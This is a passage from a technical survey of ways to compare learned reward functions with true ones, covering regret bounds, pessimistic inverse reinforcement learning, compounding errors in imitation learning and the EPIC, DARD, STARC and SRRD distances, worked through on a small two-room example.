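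Measuring error under the trained policy's visits does detect the error in R2, but it isn't sufficient alone either. Suppose a fifth reward is correct everywhere except that it assigns −1 to the step from H to H. The optimiser avoids H and goes right, where the learned reward is correct, so the average error under the trained policy's visits is 0, but the regret is again 9. This time the whole error is in the first term of the bound, which measures how much the learned reward undervalues the expert's path.

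The table also shows that no choice of visit distribution fixes the problems with scaling and shaping. R3 and R4 are both harmless, but R3 has the highest average error in every column, and R4 ties with R2 in two of them.

### When the expert's visits are enough

Error measured on the expert's visits alone is enough to bound the regret in one case, when the learned reward never exceeds the true one. The second term of the bound then cannot be positive, so the regret is at most the expert-weighted error divided by 1 − γ. Zhao and colleagues build their theory of inverse reinforcement learning on this fact.

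They work with episodes of H steps and compare values instead of raw rewards. Write V_h^π(s; r) for the reward that policy π expects to collect from step h onwards, starting in state s, when the reward function is r. Their distance under the visits of π is

$$d^\pi(r, r') = \max_h\; \mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\,\big|V_h^\pi(s_h; r) - V_h^\pi(s_h; r')\big|$$

which is the average gap in value over the states that π reaches at step h, for the worst h. A stricter distance, d^all, is the largest d^π over all policies.

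If we extend these definitions to the discounted two-room example, R2 has distance 0 from the true reward under the expert's visits. Its d^all is 20, because the expected return from room T is 2/0.1 = 20 under R2 and 0 under the true reward. R4 has distance 10 even under the expert's visits, because shaping moves the reward for room H to the step before the agent enters it. Shaping can therefore increase the distance even when we compare values.

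Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for planning has two conditions. The learned reward must be within ε of the true reward in d^π for some near-optimal policy π, such as one whose true return is within ε̄ of the best. It must also be no higher than the true reward anywhere. Any policy that comes within ε′ of the optimum for the learned reward then has a true regret of at most ε + ε′ + 2ε̄. The bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because values already add up the rewards over an episode. Zhao and colleagues stress that the second condition is necessary, and R2 shows why. With π as the expert, R2 meets the first condition perfectly but breaks the second by assigning 2 to a step worth 0.

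Whole feasible sets can be compared using the formula from the previous section, which turns any value function V and any non-negative penalty function A into a feasible reward. Putting the estimated transitions and the estimated expert policy into the same formula gives an estimated reward for the same V and A. The distance between the true and estimated sets is the largest d^π or d^all between these two rewards over all choices of V and A. It is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance, which only requires each reward to have a nearby reward in the other set.

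Zhao and colleagues depart from the measures of Metelli and colleagues because those measures require values to be close in every state, including states that no policy can reach, which is realistic only for a learner with a simulator. They depart from the measure of Lindner and colleagues because it takes too little account of errors in the estimated transitions. Zhao and colleagues construct pairs of problems that are at distance 0 under that measure but whose reward sets are at distance 1 in d^all.

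The offline algorithm estimates the transitions and the expert's policy by counting. It then applies pessimism by subtracting a penalty from the learned reward, larger where there is less data, so that with high probability the result never exceeds the true reward for the same V and A. The online version first explores the environment to find a policy that reaches every reachable part of it reasonably often, then runs the offline algorithm on data collected with that policy.

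The table shows how many episodes they prove sufficient when ε is small, omitting most logarithmic factors. S and A are now the numbers of states and actions, and C* measures how well the data cover the policy under evaluation. L is the logarithm of the number of value functions needed to approximate every V under consideration, and is at most about S.

| Data | Visits used in the distance | Order of the number of episodes |
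|---|---|---|
| Offline, any behaviour policy | One chosen evaluation policy's | H⁴SC*L / ε² |
| Offline, any behaviour policy | The expert's | H³SC*L / ε² |
| Offline, full expert trajectories | The expert's | H³SL / ε² |
| Online exploration with expert feedback | Every policy's | H⁴SAL / ε² |

The two rows for the expert's visits also assume that the rewards under consideration are at most 1 in absolute value. The last two rows show that a guarantee for every policy increases the number of episodes by a factor of HA, and the learner must also be allowed to explore and to question the expert along the way.

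These results are close to the best possible. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of H²SC*·min(S, A)/ε² episodes offline and H³SA·min(S, A)/ε² online. When there are no more states than actions and V is unrestricted, the remaining gap is a factor of H² offline and H online.

As in the earlier work on feasible sets, an accurate estimate of the set doesn't identify which reward in it is the expert's. The guarantee that the learned reward never exceeds the true one therefore helps only someone who picks the right V and A.

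### The largest error over actions, averaged over states

One can also combine the two measures by taking the largest error over the actions in each state and then averaging over states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure error in action values this way, giving more weight to states that the observed agent has visited often.

In the two rooms, the mixture wouldn't help with raw rewards. R2 is right about both actions in S and about H, so its error under the expert's visits is still 0. The mixture does help with action values, because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it. R2 gives going right from S a value of 18 instead of its true value of 0. The expert spends 10% of its time in S, so the mixed error is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. But an evaluator can only compute this error if they know the true value of going right, which an expert who always goes left never shows.

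There is a regret bound for this measure too, and its proof shows whose visits matter. Let Q̂ be an estimate of the optimal action values Q*, let π̂ choose the action with the highest Q̂ in each state, and define

$$e(s) = \max_a |\hat Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|$$

The proof starts with the telescoping sum that made potential shaping harmless. Along any trajectory,

$$V^*(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t) - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\big)$$

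Average both sides over the trajectories of π̂. The left side becomes J(π*), because V* is the best achievable return from each start state. Subtracting the return of π̂ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t) - R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Given the state and the action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is Q*(s_t, a_t), by definition. Hence

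$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\hat\pi(s))\big]$$

This is the performance difference lemma for the case where one of the policies is optimal. The bracketed term is the value lost by taking π̂'s action once and acting optimally afterwards, and the lemma averages this loss over the states π̂ visits.

As in Singh and Yee's proof, the action with the highest estimate can fall short of the best one by at most twice the largest error, so the bracket is at most 2e(s). Substituting this into the lemma yields

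$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\hat\pi}}[e(s)]$$

Replacing e(s) with its largest value over all states gives their bound for action values. The averaged bound is tighter, but it depends on how often the new policy visits each state.

Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives a version that averages over the expert's visits. But the bracket then contains the values of π̂ instead of the optimal values, and an estimate close to Q* does not bound them.

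A small change to the two-room example shows how much can go wrong if we use the expert's visits anyway. Give the agent two actions in room T, "work" for a reward of 0.99 per step and "idle" for 0, both of which keep it in T. Going right is now almost as good as going left, provided that the agent works when it gets there. Suppose the estimates are correct in H and slightly wrong elsewhere:

| State and action | True value Q* | Estimate Q̂ |
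|---|---|---|
| S, left | 9 | 8.95 |
| S, right | 8.91 | 8.96 |
| T, work | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| T, idle | 8.91 | 9.41 |

The agent goes right and idles forever, so it earns nothing and its regret is 9. The average of e(s) under the expert's visits is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and putting that into the formula would suggest a regret of at most 0.1. The average under the new policy's visits is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.455, which gives a bound of 9.1.

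If the estimates had been exact in every state the expert visits, the agent would have chosen correctly in all of them and never entered T. Instead, a small error in those states led it into T, where the errors were ten times as large.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning met this problem earlier in a simpler form. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on an expert's recorded states and actions to train a policy that predicts the action from the state, without using a reward. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the policy's errors compound, with a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

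*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result for a task of T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. If the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the expert's states, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and after it the policy may be in states unlike its training data and incur the maximum cost for up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes never affected later states.

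They also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the growth really is quadratic for small ε. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its input is the correct previous item during training and its own previous prediction at test time. The formula they quote for the expected number of mistakes gives about 29 in a sequence of 100 when the training error rate is 1%.

If the disagreement is instead measured under the learner's own visits and equals ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof by Ross and colleagues replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time and adds up the differences in cost, which is the performance difference lemma for episodes of fixed length. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is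 a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with T. When one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε, no better than before.

Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), uses this. It trains a policy on expert data, runs that policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the policy visited, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. In experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

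The comparison is further evidence that error under the expert's visits is a poor measure of learned rewards. A cloned policy with zero error under those visits never makes a mistake, since it can leave the expert's states only by making a mistake in one of them. R2 also has zero error under the expert's visits, but an agent that optimises it loses all the true reward it could have earned, because an optimiser leaves the expert's path whenever the learned reward is higher somewhere else.

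More recent theory is more favourable to cloning. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a result for cloning that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the total reward of an episode stays bounded however long the episode is, then the number of demonstrations needed does not depend explicitly on episode length. Maximising the likelihood over whole trajectories brings the learner's distribution of trajectories, which already includes the consequences of its mistakes, close to the expert's.

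The result depends on clean demonstrations, though. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and a learner meant to match the expert without the noise. Once η exceeds roughly one over the length of the task, the number of samples needed to learn from recorded trajectories grows exponentially with length. At 20% noise, only about one 31-step demonstration in a thousand is free of noise. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in the states the learner visits, the number of samples grows only polynomially. In tests on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, their query-based method did about as well as cloning when the expert was clean and much better when the expert was noisy.

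Continuous control is also harder. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure cannot stop errors from compounding exponentially in this setting, and it examines changes in how people collect the data instead.

Another condition fails when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, for instance because the expert sees more than the learner does. In experiments on simulated bodies, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning's performance depended strongly on task length, and DAgger's less so. Other researchers had found little dependence on length in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert's policy, so the paper suggests that the learner's inability to represent it may matter more than a shortage of data.

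In such cases, the expert's visits may be the wrong weights even for a perfectly accurate evaluator. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there, so practising from the expert's mid-air states is of little use to it. They prove that it helps to also start practice from states that good policies within the learner's abilities would visit. Nobody knows those policies in advance, so the researchers take the extra states from other recorded behaviour, such as imperfect demonstrations by robots.

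## Comparing only what changes the ranking of policies

Both the largest error and the average error place the harmless R3 and R4 far from the true reward. Some researchers conclude that the raw difference between two rewards is the wrong thing to measure. They first canonicalise the rewards, which maps all interchangeable rewards to one standard form, and then compare the results.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues built what they believe is the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The evaluator picks one distribution over states and another over actions, and neither has to match how the environment behaves. Let S and S′ be two independent draws of a state, and let A be a draw of an action. The canonically shaped reward is

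$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$$

The first expectation is the average reward for taking a random action in s′ and landing in a random state. The second is the same average for s, and the third also averages over all starting states.

To see why shaping disappears, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and write Φ̄ for the average potential of a random state. The four terms then change by

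$$\begin{aligned}
R(s,a,s') &: \quad \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\\
\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] &: \quad \gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')\\
-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] &: \quad -\gamma\bar\Phi + \Phi(s)\\
-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')] &: \quad -\gamma^2\bar\Phi + \gamma\bar\Phi
\end{aligned}$$

and the changes add up to zero.

The step from S to H in the two-room example illustrates this. If the three states are equally likely, the reward ignores the action, and the true reward is 0 on the five jumps that cannot happen, then the true reward averages 1/3 over steps from H and 1/9 overall. The canonical reward is 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 0 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. R4 assigns 9 to the same step, and its shaping also changes the rewards for impossible jumps to −10 for leaving H in either direction and 9 for going from T to H. The four terms are now 9, −6, −3 and 0.2, which again sum to 0.2.

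Canonical rewards still differ in scale, so EPIC compares them by their correlation. A week of temperatures in Celsius correlates perfectly with the same week in Fahrenheit, even though the numbers differ. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over transitions from the coverage distribution, the Pearson distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

EPIC is the Pearson distance between the canonically shaped rewards. This distance is 0 when the rewards have a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they have a perfect negative correlation.

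Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards in a small grid world that lead to the same route if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent may slip, one of the rewards makes it worth accepting a small penalty to keep away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, so it detects a difference that watching a trained agent in the non-slippery version would not reveal.

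Averaging also reduces the effect of an error on any single transition. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error of λ on the transition (x, u, x′) changes EPIC's shaping by at most λ(1 + γp(x))p(u)p(x′), where p is the probability of the state or action under the evaluator's distributions. With 1,000 equally likely states and 10 equally likely actions, an error of 100 changes the shaping by at most about 0.01. They therefore recommend broad distributions.

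### The guarantee behind EPIC

If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J_{R_A}(\pi_A) - J_{R_A}(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)}{1-\gamma}$$

The constant K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability that π_A or π_B makes any given transition is at most K times that transition's coverage probability. K has the same role as the coverage coefficient but is stricter, because the bound must hold at each time step instead of on average over the whole run.

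The bound is loose in practice. Suppose the coverage distribution gives equal weight to the four possible moves in the two-room example. The expert makes the step from S to H with certainty at time 0, so K must be 4. At γ = 0.9 the constants multiply to 640. For a reward whose norm is 1, guaranteeing a regret below 1 takes an EPIC distance below 0.0016. Uniform coverage of all transitions allows K to reach the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise broad coverage of plausible transitions while leaving out the impossible ones. (For continuous spaces they replace K with a distance between distributions and assume that the reward is smooth.)

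Still, the EPIC distance does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the same value gives a guarantee in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. K must be adjusted to the policies that are optimal in each environment.

### Two simpler distances

The simpler repair is to measure the raw distance between the true reward and the closest rescaled and reshaped version of the learned reward. This nearly works, but doubling the true reward doubles the distance. Letting both rewards vary is worse, because one can shrink both towards zero, and the distance between them shrinks to zero too. Gleave and colleagues instead divide the raw distance by the distance from the zero reward to the true one, and call the result Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC).

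NPEC runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scale and shaping, but the distance from R_A to R_B can differ from the distance from R_B to R_A. That makes it only a premetric, a function about which we know no more than that everything is at distance zero from itself. (Premetrics have their uses: *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) builds its loss for deploying a learned reward on them, because some of the dissimilarities it covers are not metrics.)

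Computation is a more serious problem. Outside small environments, finding the closest version requires gradient descent, which may stop before reaching it. The numerator and denominator are then both too high, so their ratio can be too high or too low. In PointMass, a task where an agent accelerates along a line to reach the origin, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The NPEC comparisons took 31 hours, and the EPIC comparisons took under two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

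The other baseline, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), skips canonicalisation. The evaluator records some episodes, adds up each episode's reward under each function separately, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. This works in the two-room example. The only returns are those of left and right, so R1, R3 and R4 are at distance 0 from the true reward and R2 is at distance 1.

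It works because every episode starts in S. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every return, and shifting all returns by the same constant doesn't change their correlation. If half the episodes started in an identical copy of S, and both the truth and R2 were shaped with a potential of 100 at S and −100 at the copy, returns would lie between −100 and −82 from S and between 100 and 118 from the copy. The starting state would then explain almost all the variation, so the correlation would rise to 0.996, and the distance between the truth and R2, the one harmful reward, would drop from 1 to 0.04. Shaping two identical rewards with opposite potentials would put them almost as far apart as possible. In PointMass, where the start is random, ERC put equivalent rewards 0.56 apart.

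### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

EPIC needs a reward for every pair of states, including pairs that no action connects. This is harmless for a hand-written reward but not for a learned one, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. If a home robot's training data never include teleporting across a room, the learned reward for that move is arbitrary, yet EPIC includes it in its average.

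In the two-room example, a learned reward could equal R4 on the four possible moves but be 0 on the impossible jumps, where the shaping would have required −10 and 9. This difference changes no policy's return, but with equal weight on the four moves, it raises the EPIC distance from the true reward from 0 to 0.65, not far below the 0.77 for the harmful R2.

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment:

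$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The evaluator may have to learn the model too. The last step, as in EPIC, is to compute a Pearson distance. DARD gives up robustness to arbitrary changes in the environment. Wulfe and colleagues consider this worthwhile in physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between training and deployment.

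The final term can still include impossible transitions, because it pairs a state that follows s with a state that follows s′, and there may be no action that leads from the first to the second. For the step from S to H, S′ may be T and S″ is H, so DARD uses the reward for jumping from T to H. The version of R4 with zeros on the jumps is therefore still at distance 0.30, less than half the EPIC distance. Wulfe and colleagues accept such pairs because the pairs are much closer to physically possible transitions than the ones EPIC uses. They also report that learned rewards are fairly insensitive to the small errors that result.

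Skalse and colleagues raise further objections to DARD. Its canonical reward generally isn't a shaped version of the original, because the last term depends jointly on s and s′, whereas a potential depends on a single state. Nobody has shown that the canonical reward ranks policies as the original does. Applying the transformation twice can give a different answer from applying it once. DARD also has no regret bound, so two rewards might be close under it even though optimizing one leads to large regret under the other.

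### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances with three steps.

1. A linear canonicalisation function c maps R to a reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. Dividing c(R) by its norm removes the scale. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.
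3. A metric gives the distance between the two standardised rewards. It may be any norm of their difference, or any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

EPIC follows the same pattern. If the coverage distribution matches the distributions used for canonicalisation, EPIC is half the weighted Euclidean distance between the normalised canonical rewards. The important difference is that, in the first step, EPIC and DARD remove shaping but leave S'-redistribution in place.

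The handiest canonicalisation function is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Fix any policy π, such as picking actions at random, and let V^π(s) be its expected return from state s under R. Then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

where S′ is a state that the action a can lead to from s. The expectation is the return from taking action a once and following π afterwards, usually written Q^π(s, a). VAL is therefore Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage function of π.

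Advantages contain everything that matters for ranking policies. The performance difference lemma holds for any two policies, not only when one of them is optimal:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

So if two rewards give π the same advantages, every other policy gains or loses the same amount relative to π under both.

In the two-room example, let π go left or right with equal probability. Under the true reward, left is worth 9 and right is worth 0, so V^π(S) = 4.5 and the advantages at S are +4.5 for left and −4.5 for right. The advantages in the two rooms are zero because there is nothing to decide there. At S, the advantages of left and right are +3.6 and −3.6 under R1, −4.5 and +4.5 under R2, +45 and −45 under R3, and +4.5 and −4.5 under R4. After normalising, the advantages for R1, R3 and R4 equal those for the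 true reward, and those for R2 are their negatives.

The table compares the three distances. EPIC and DARD weight the four possible moves equally, and the STARC distance is halved so that it also runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | STARC (VAL) | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
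| R4 with 0 on impossible jumps | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

R1 has a small positive distance from the true reward under EPIC and DARD because it is a scaled and shaped version of that reward only on the four possible moves.

EPIC and VAL both remove shaping by adding γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward, where V is a value function. EPIC's V comes from a hypothetical environment in which every action moves the agent to a random state drawn from EPIC's state distribution. If m(s) is the average reward for leaving s and M is the overall average, the value of s under random actions in this environment is m(s) + γM/(1 − γ). Substituting this value into R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) gives R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM, which is EPIC's canonically shaped reward. VAL uses values from the real environment and also averages over the next states that can occur there.

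### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

A sound distance limits how much normalised regret is possible, and a complete distance guarantees that some is. In full, d is complete if there is a positive constant L such that for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies J_R̂(π₂) ≥ J_R̂(π₁) and

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

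The definition also requires d to be zero between two rewards if each gives all policies equal value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound (Theorem 1) and complete (Theorem 2). A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

The soundness proof takes the regret argument used for the L-infinity distance and applies it to the standardised rewards. Shaping and redistribution do not change the differences between policies' returns, so multiplying the resulting bound by the scale that normalisation removed gives a regret bound for the original reward.

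Choosing the norm and the metric well gives an explicit constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of returns, from the worst policy to the best, is itself a norm on canonical rewards. If we normalise by this range and measure with the sup norm, the proof yields

$$\text{normalised regret} \;\le\; \frac{2\,d(R,\hat R)}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the familiar bound, now without its sensitivity to scale and shaping.

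Skalse and colleagues prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics d₁ and d₂ are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that there are positive constants ℓ and u such that ℓd₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ ud₁ for every pair of rewards. They draw the ambitious conclusion that STARC is "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between rewards.

### The angle between two rewards

Such a distance exists for a geometric reason. A reward function and a visit distribution are both vectors with one entry per transition, and a policy's return is the dot product of the reward and the policy's visit distribution, divided by 1 − γ. The visit distributions of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. This polytope has zero width in many directions, because the transition probabilities restrict which combinations of visits are possible.

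Changing the reward in a direction perpendicular to the polytope of visit distributions changes every policy's return by the same amount. These directions are the potential shapings and S'-redistributions. Canonicalisation collapses them, leaving |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions for |S| states and |A| actions. In the remaining space, an optimal policy corresponds to a point of the polytope that lies furthest in the direction of the reward. Only the reward's direction in this space affects the ranking of policies, and every STARC distance is bilipschitz equivalent to the angle between the two rewards after projection onto it.

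The two-room example has one real decision, so for rewards that ignore the action inside each room, the space shrinks to a line. Each such reward favors one choice, the other, or neither. The STARC column of the table therefore contains only zeros and ones, and small errors in R1 made no difference.

### Should the distance depend on the environment?

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. We can reproduce their construction by taking the true two-room reward and its negative, and adding 100 to the reward for the impossible jump from H to T in both. The optimal policy goes left under one reward and right under the other, so the normalised regret is 1. But the 100 dominates both canonical rewards, so their EPIC distance is only 0.03. We can bring the distance as close to zero as we like by increasing the shared number.

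This is consistent with the regret bound for EPIC, because that bound contains ‖R‖₂, which grows with the added number. The disagreement is over whether to compare the regret with that norm or with the range of achievable returns, which Skalse and colleagues prefer.

The same example could also be used to defend EPIC. If someone builds a door from H to T, going left and through the door is optimal under both rewards, because 100 outweighs everything else. Across buildings, the two rewards agree on most of what matters, so a small distance is a fair summary. Gleave and colleagues chose to ignore the dynamics because an engineer often doesn't know the environment in which the reward will be used.

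STARC avoids the objection about environments with random next states because its distance depends on the environment. When actions have no influence on the next state, STARC maps every reward that depends only on states to zero, so the distance between any two such rewards is 0.

However, one result of Skalse and colleagues counts against EPIC even for an engineer who knows nothing about the dynamics. Suppose that only one action in one state gives any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads back to the same state and 0.1 if it leads elsewhere, and another swaps the two amounts. Under any transition probabilities, both reward functions give a higher return to policies that take the action more often, so they rank policies the same way. Yet no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other, and their EPIC distance is positive.

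STARC is a strong choice for someone who knows the deployment environment. Its result applies only to that environment, though, so a new floor plan requires a new calculation. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a real limitation, because an evaluator can use the transitions of whichever environment they plan to evaluate, and VAL needs only samples of them. They also describe versions that don't use the dynamics at all, but these have weaker guarantees.

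### How complete is the answer?

The theorems guarantee that the constants U and L exist, but not that they are a useful size. The proofs rely on any two norms in a finite-dimensional space being within constant factors of each other, and these factors can grow with the dimension. For example, the sum of the absolute values of n numbers can be n times the largest of them, and a reward for 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. In continuous spaces such factors may not exist, and Skalse and colleagues leave extending their theory to those spaces for future work.

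The constant U can be large even in a tiny environment. Suppose an episode starts in state X with probability 0.999 and in state Y with probability 0.001, and ends after the agent makes one choice. In X the reward is 0.01 for the right choice and −0.01 for the wrong one. In Y the rewards are 1 and −1. A learned reward is correct in Y but swaps the two rewards in X. Its optimal policy loses 91% of the range of returns. With VAL and Euclidean norms, the STARC distance is only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, because the large advantages in Y dominate both vectors. U must therefore be at least 45 here, and rarer states can require a larger U.

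Normalising by the range of returns and using the sup norm fixes this case by raising the distance to 0.91. But the weakness is now in L rather than U: if the learned reward is wrong only in Y, this version gives a distance of 91, even though no switch acceptable under the learned reward can lose more than 18% of the range. Normalising by the range also requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward, which takes the policy training that these distances are supposed to avoid. Both versions are equivalent under the uniqueness theorem, but an engineer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they use.

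Completeness also depends on the broader notion of regret, which measures the loss from the worst switch between policies that the learned reward permits. Suppose the set of visit distributions is a disc and the two rewards point in directions 10° apart. The ordinary regret, from switching from the true optimum to the learned optimum, is (1 − cos 10°)/2 of the range, or 0.8%. The worst permitted switch loses sin 10°, or 17%. The actual set is a polytope, where the ordinary regret may well be zero because the same corner can be furthest in both directions. A positive STARC distance therefore doesn't imply that a fully trained agent will lose anything. Skalse and colleagues call their definition fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one could lead to more permissive distances.

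Estimating the distance is also hard in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues tried it on Reacher, a simulated arm with an 11-dimensional state, using VAL and Euclidean norms to compare the true reward with four others.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Distance in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 | small |
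| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 if unrelated |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but a reward identical to the truth in every way that matters was given a distance of 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that summing absolute values turns all noise into positive distance. That can't fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, since it weakens any correlation between them and pulls every distance towards √2 ≈ 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. This hardly matters for ranking candidates, but a guarantee requires a distance near zero, and noise of this size hides such distances.

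In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) also object to the amount of computation VAL needs. VAL requires a value function for each reward, which in large environments means training a neural network. They find this at odds with the original aim of avoiding computationally intensive policy learning. The objection is fair but limited, because evaluating one fixed policy is easier than searching for the best one. Skalse and colleagues also note that the values can come from a different environment, designed to make them easy to compute.

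### When most transitions are missing

Nyanhongo and colleagues are mainly concerned with recorded data, where the evaluator knows the reward only for transitions that occurred. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can experience at most 400 of them. EPIC's averages also need the rewards for the other combinations.

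EPIC can fail to cancel shaping when transitions are missing. In one simulation with eight states, every reward is 1 plus random shaping. When all transitions are present, EPIC's canonical reward for a given transition is the same in every run. When a third of them are missing, its standard deviation across runs is 2.84. When 77% are missing, it is 7.36, so the shaping that should have cancelled is several times larger than the reward itself.

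Their replacement is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It builds each average from states that follow one another in the data:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{SRRD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[&\gamma R(s',A,S_1) - R(s,A,S_2) - \gamma R(S_3,A,S_4)\\
&+ \gamma^2 R(S_1,A,S_5) - \gamma R(S_2,A,S_6)\\
&+ \gamma R(S_3,A,S_6) - \gamma^2 R(S_4,A,S_5)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. S₃ is the start of any recorded transition, and S₄ follows S₃. The first line resembles EPIC, but its states come from four different distributions, so their average potentials no longer cancel. Each of the four additional terms removes one leftover potential. These terms also introduce potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel in pairs.

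The last two terms still combine states that may never have followed one another. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that some of the required transitions are likely to be in the data, because S₄ can take any value that S₁ can, and S₃ can be any non-terminal state that follows s. They also prove an upper limit on how much shaping remains, relative to the size of the reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's, and EPIC's is higher than DARD's. The theorem assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that the data contain the same transitions for both, and that hardly any transitions in the natural order are missing. Because these limits describe worst cases, SRRD may not be more accurate on a particular dataset.

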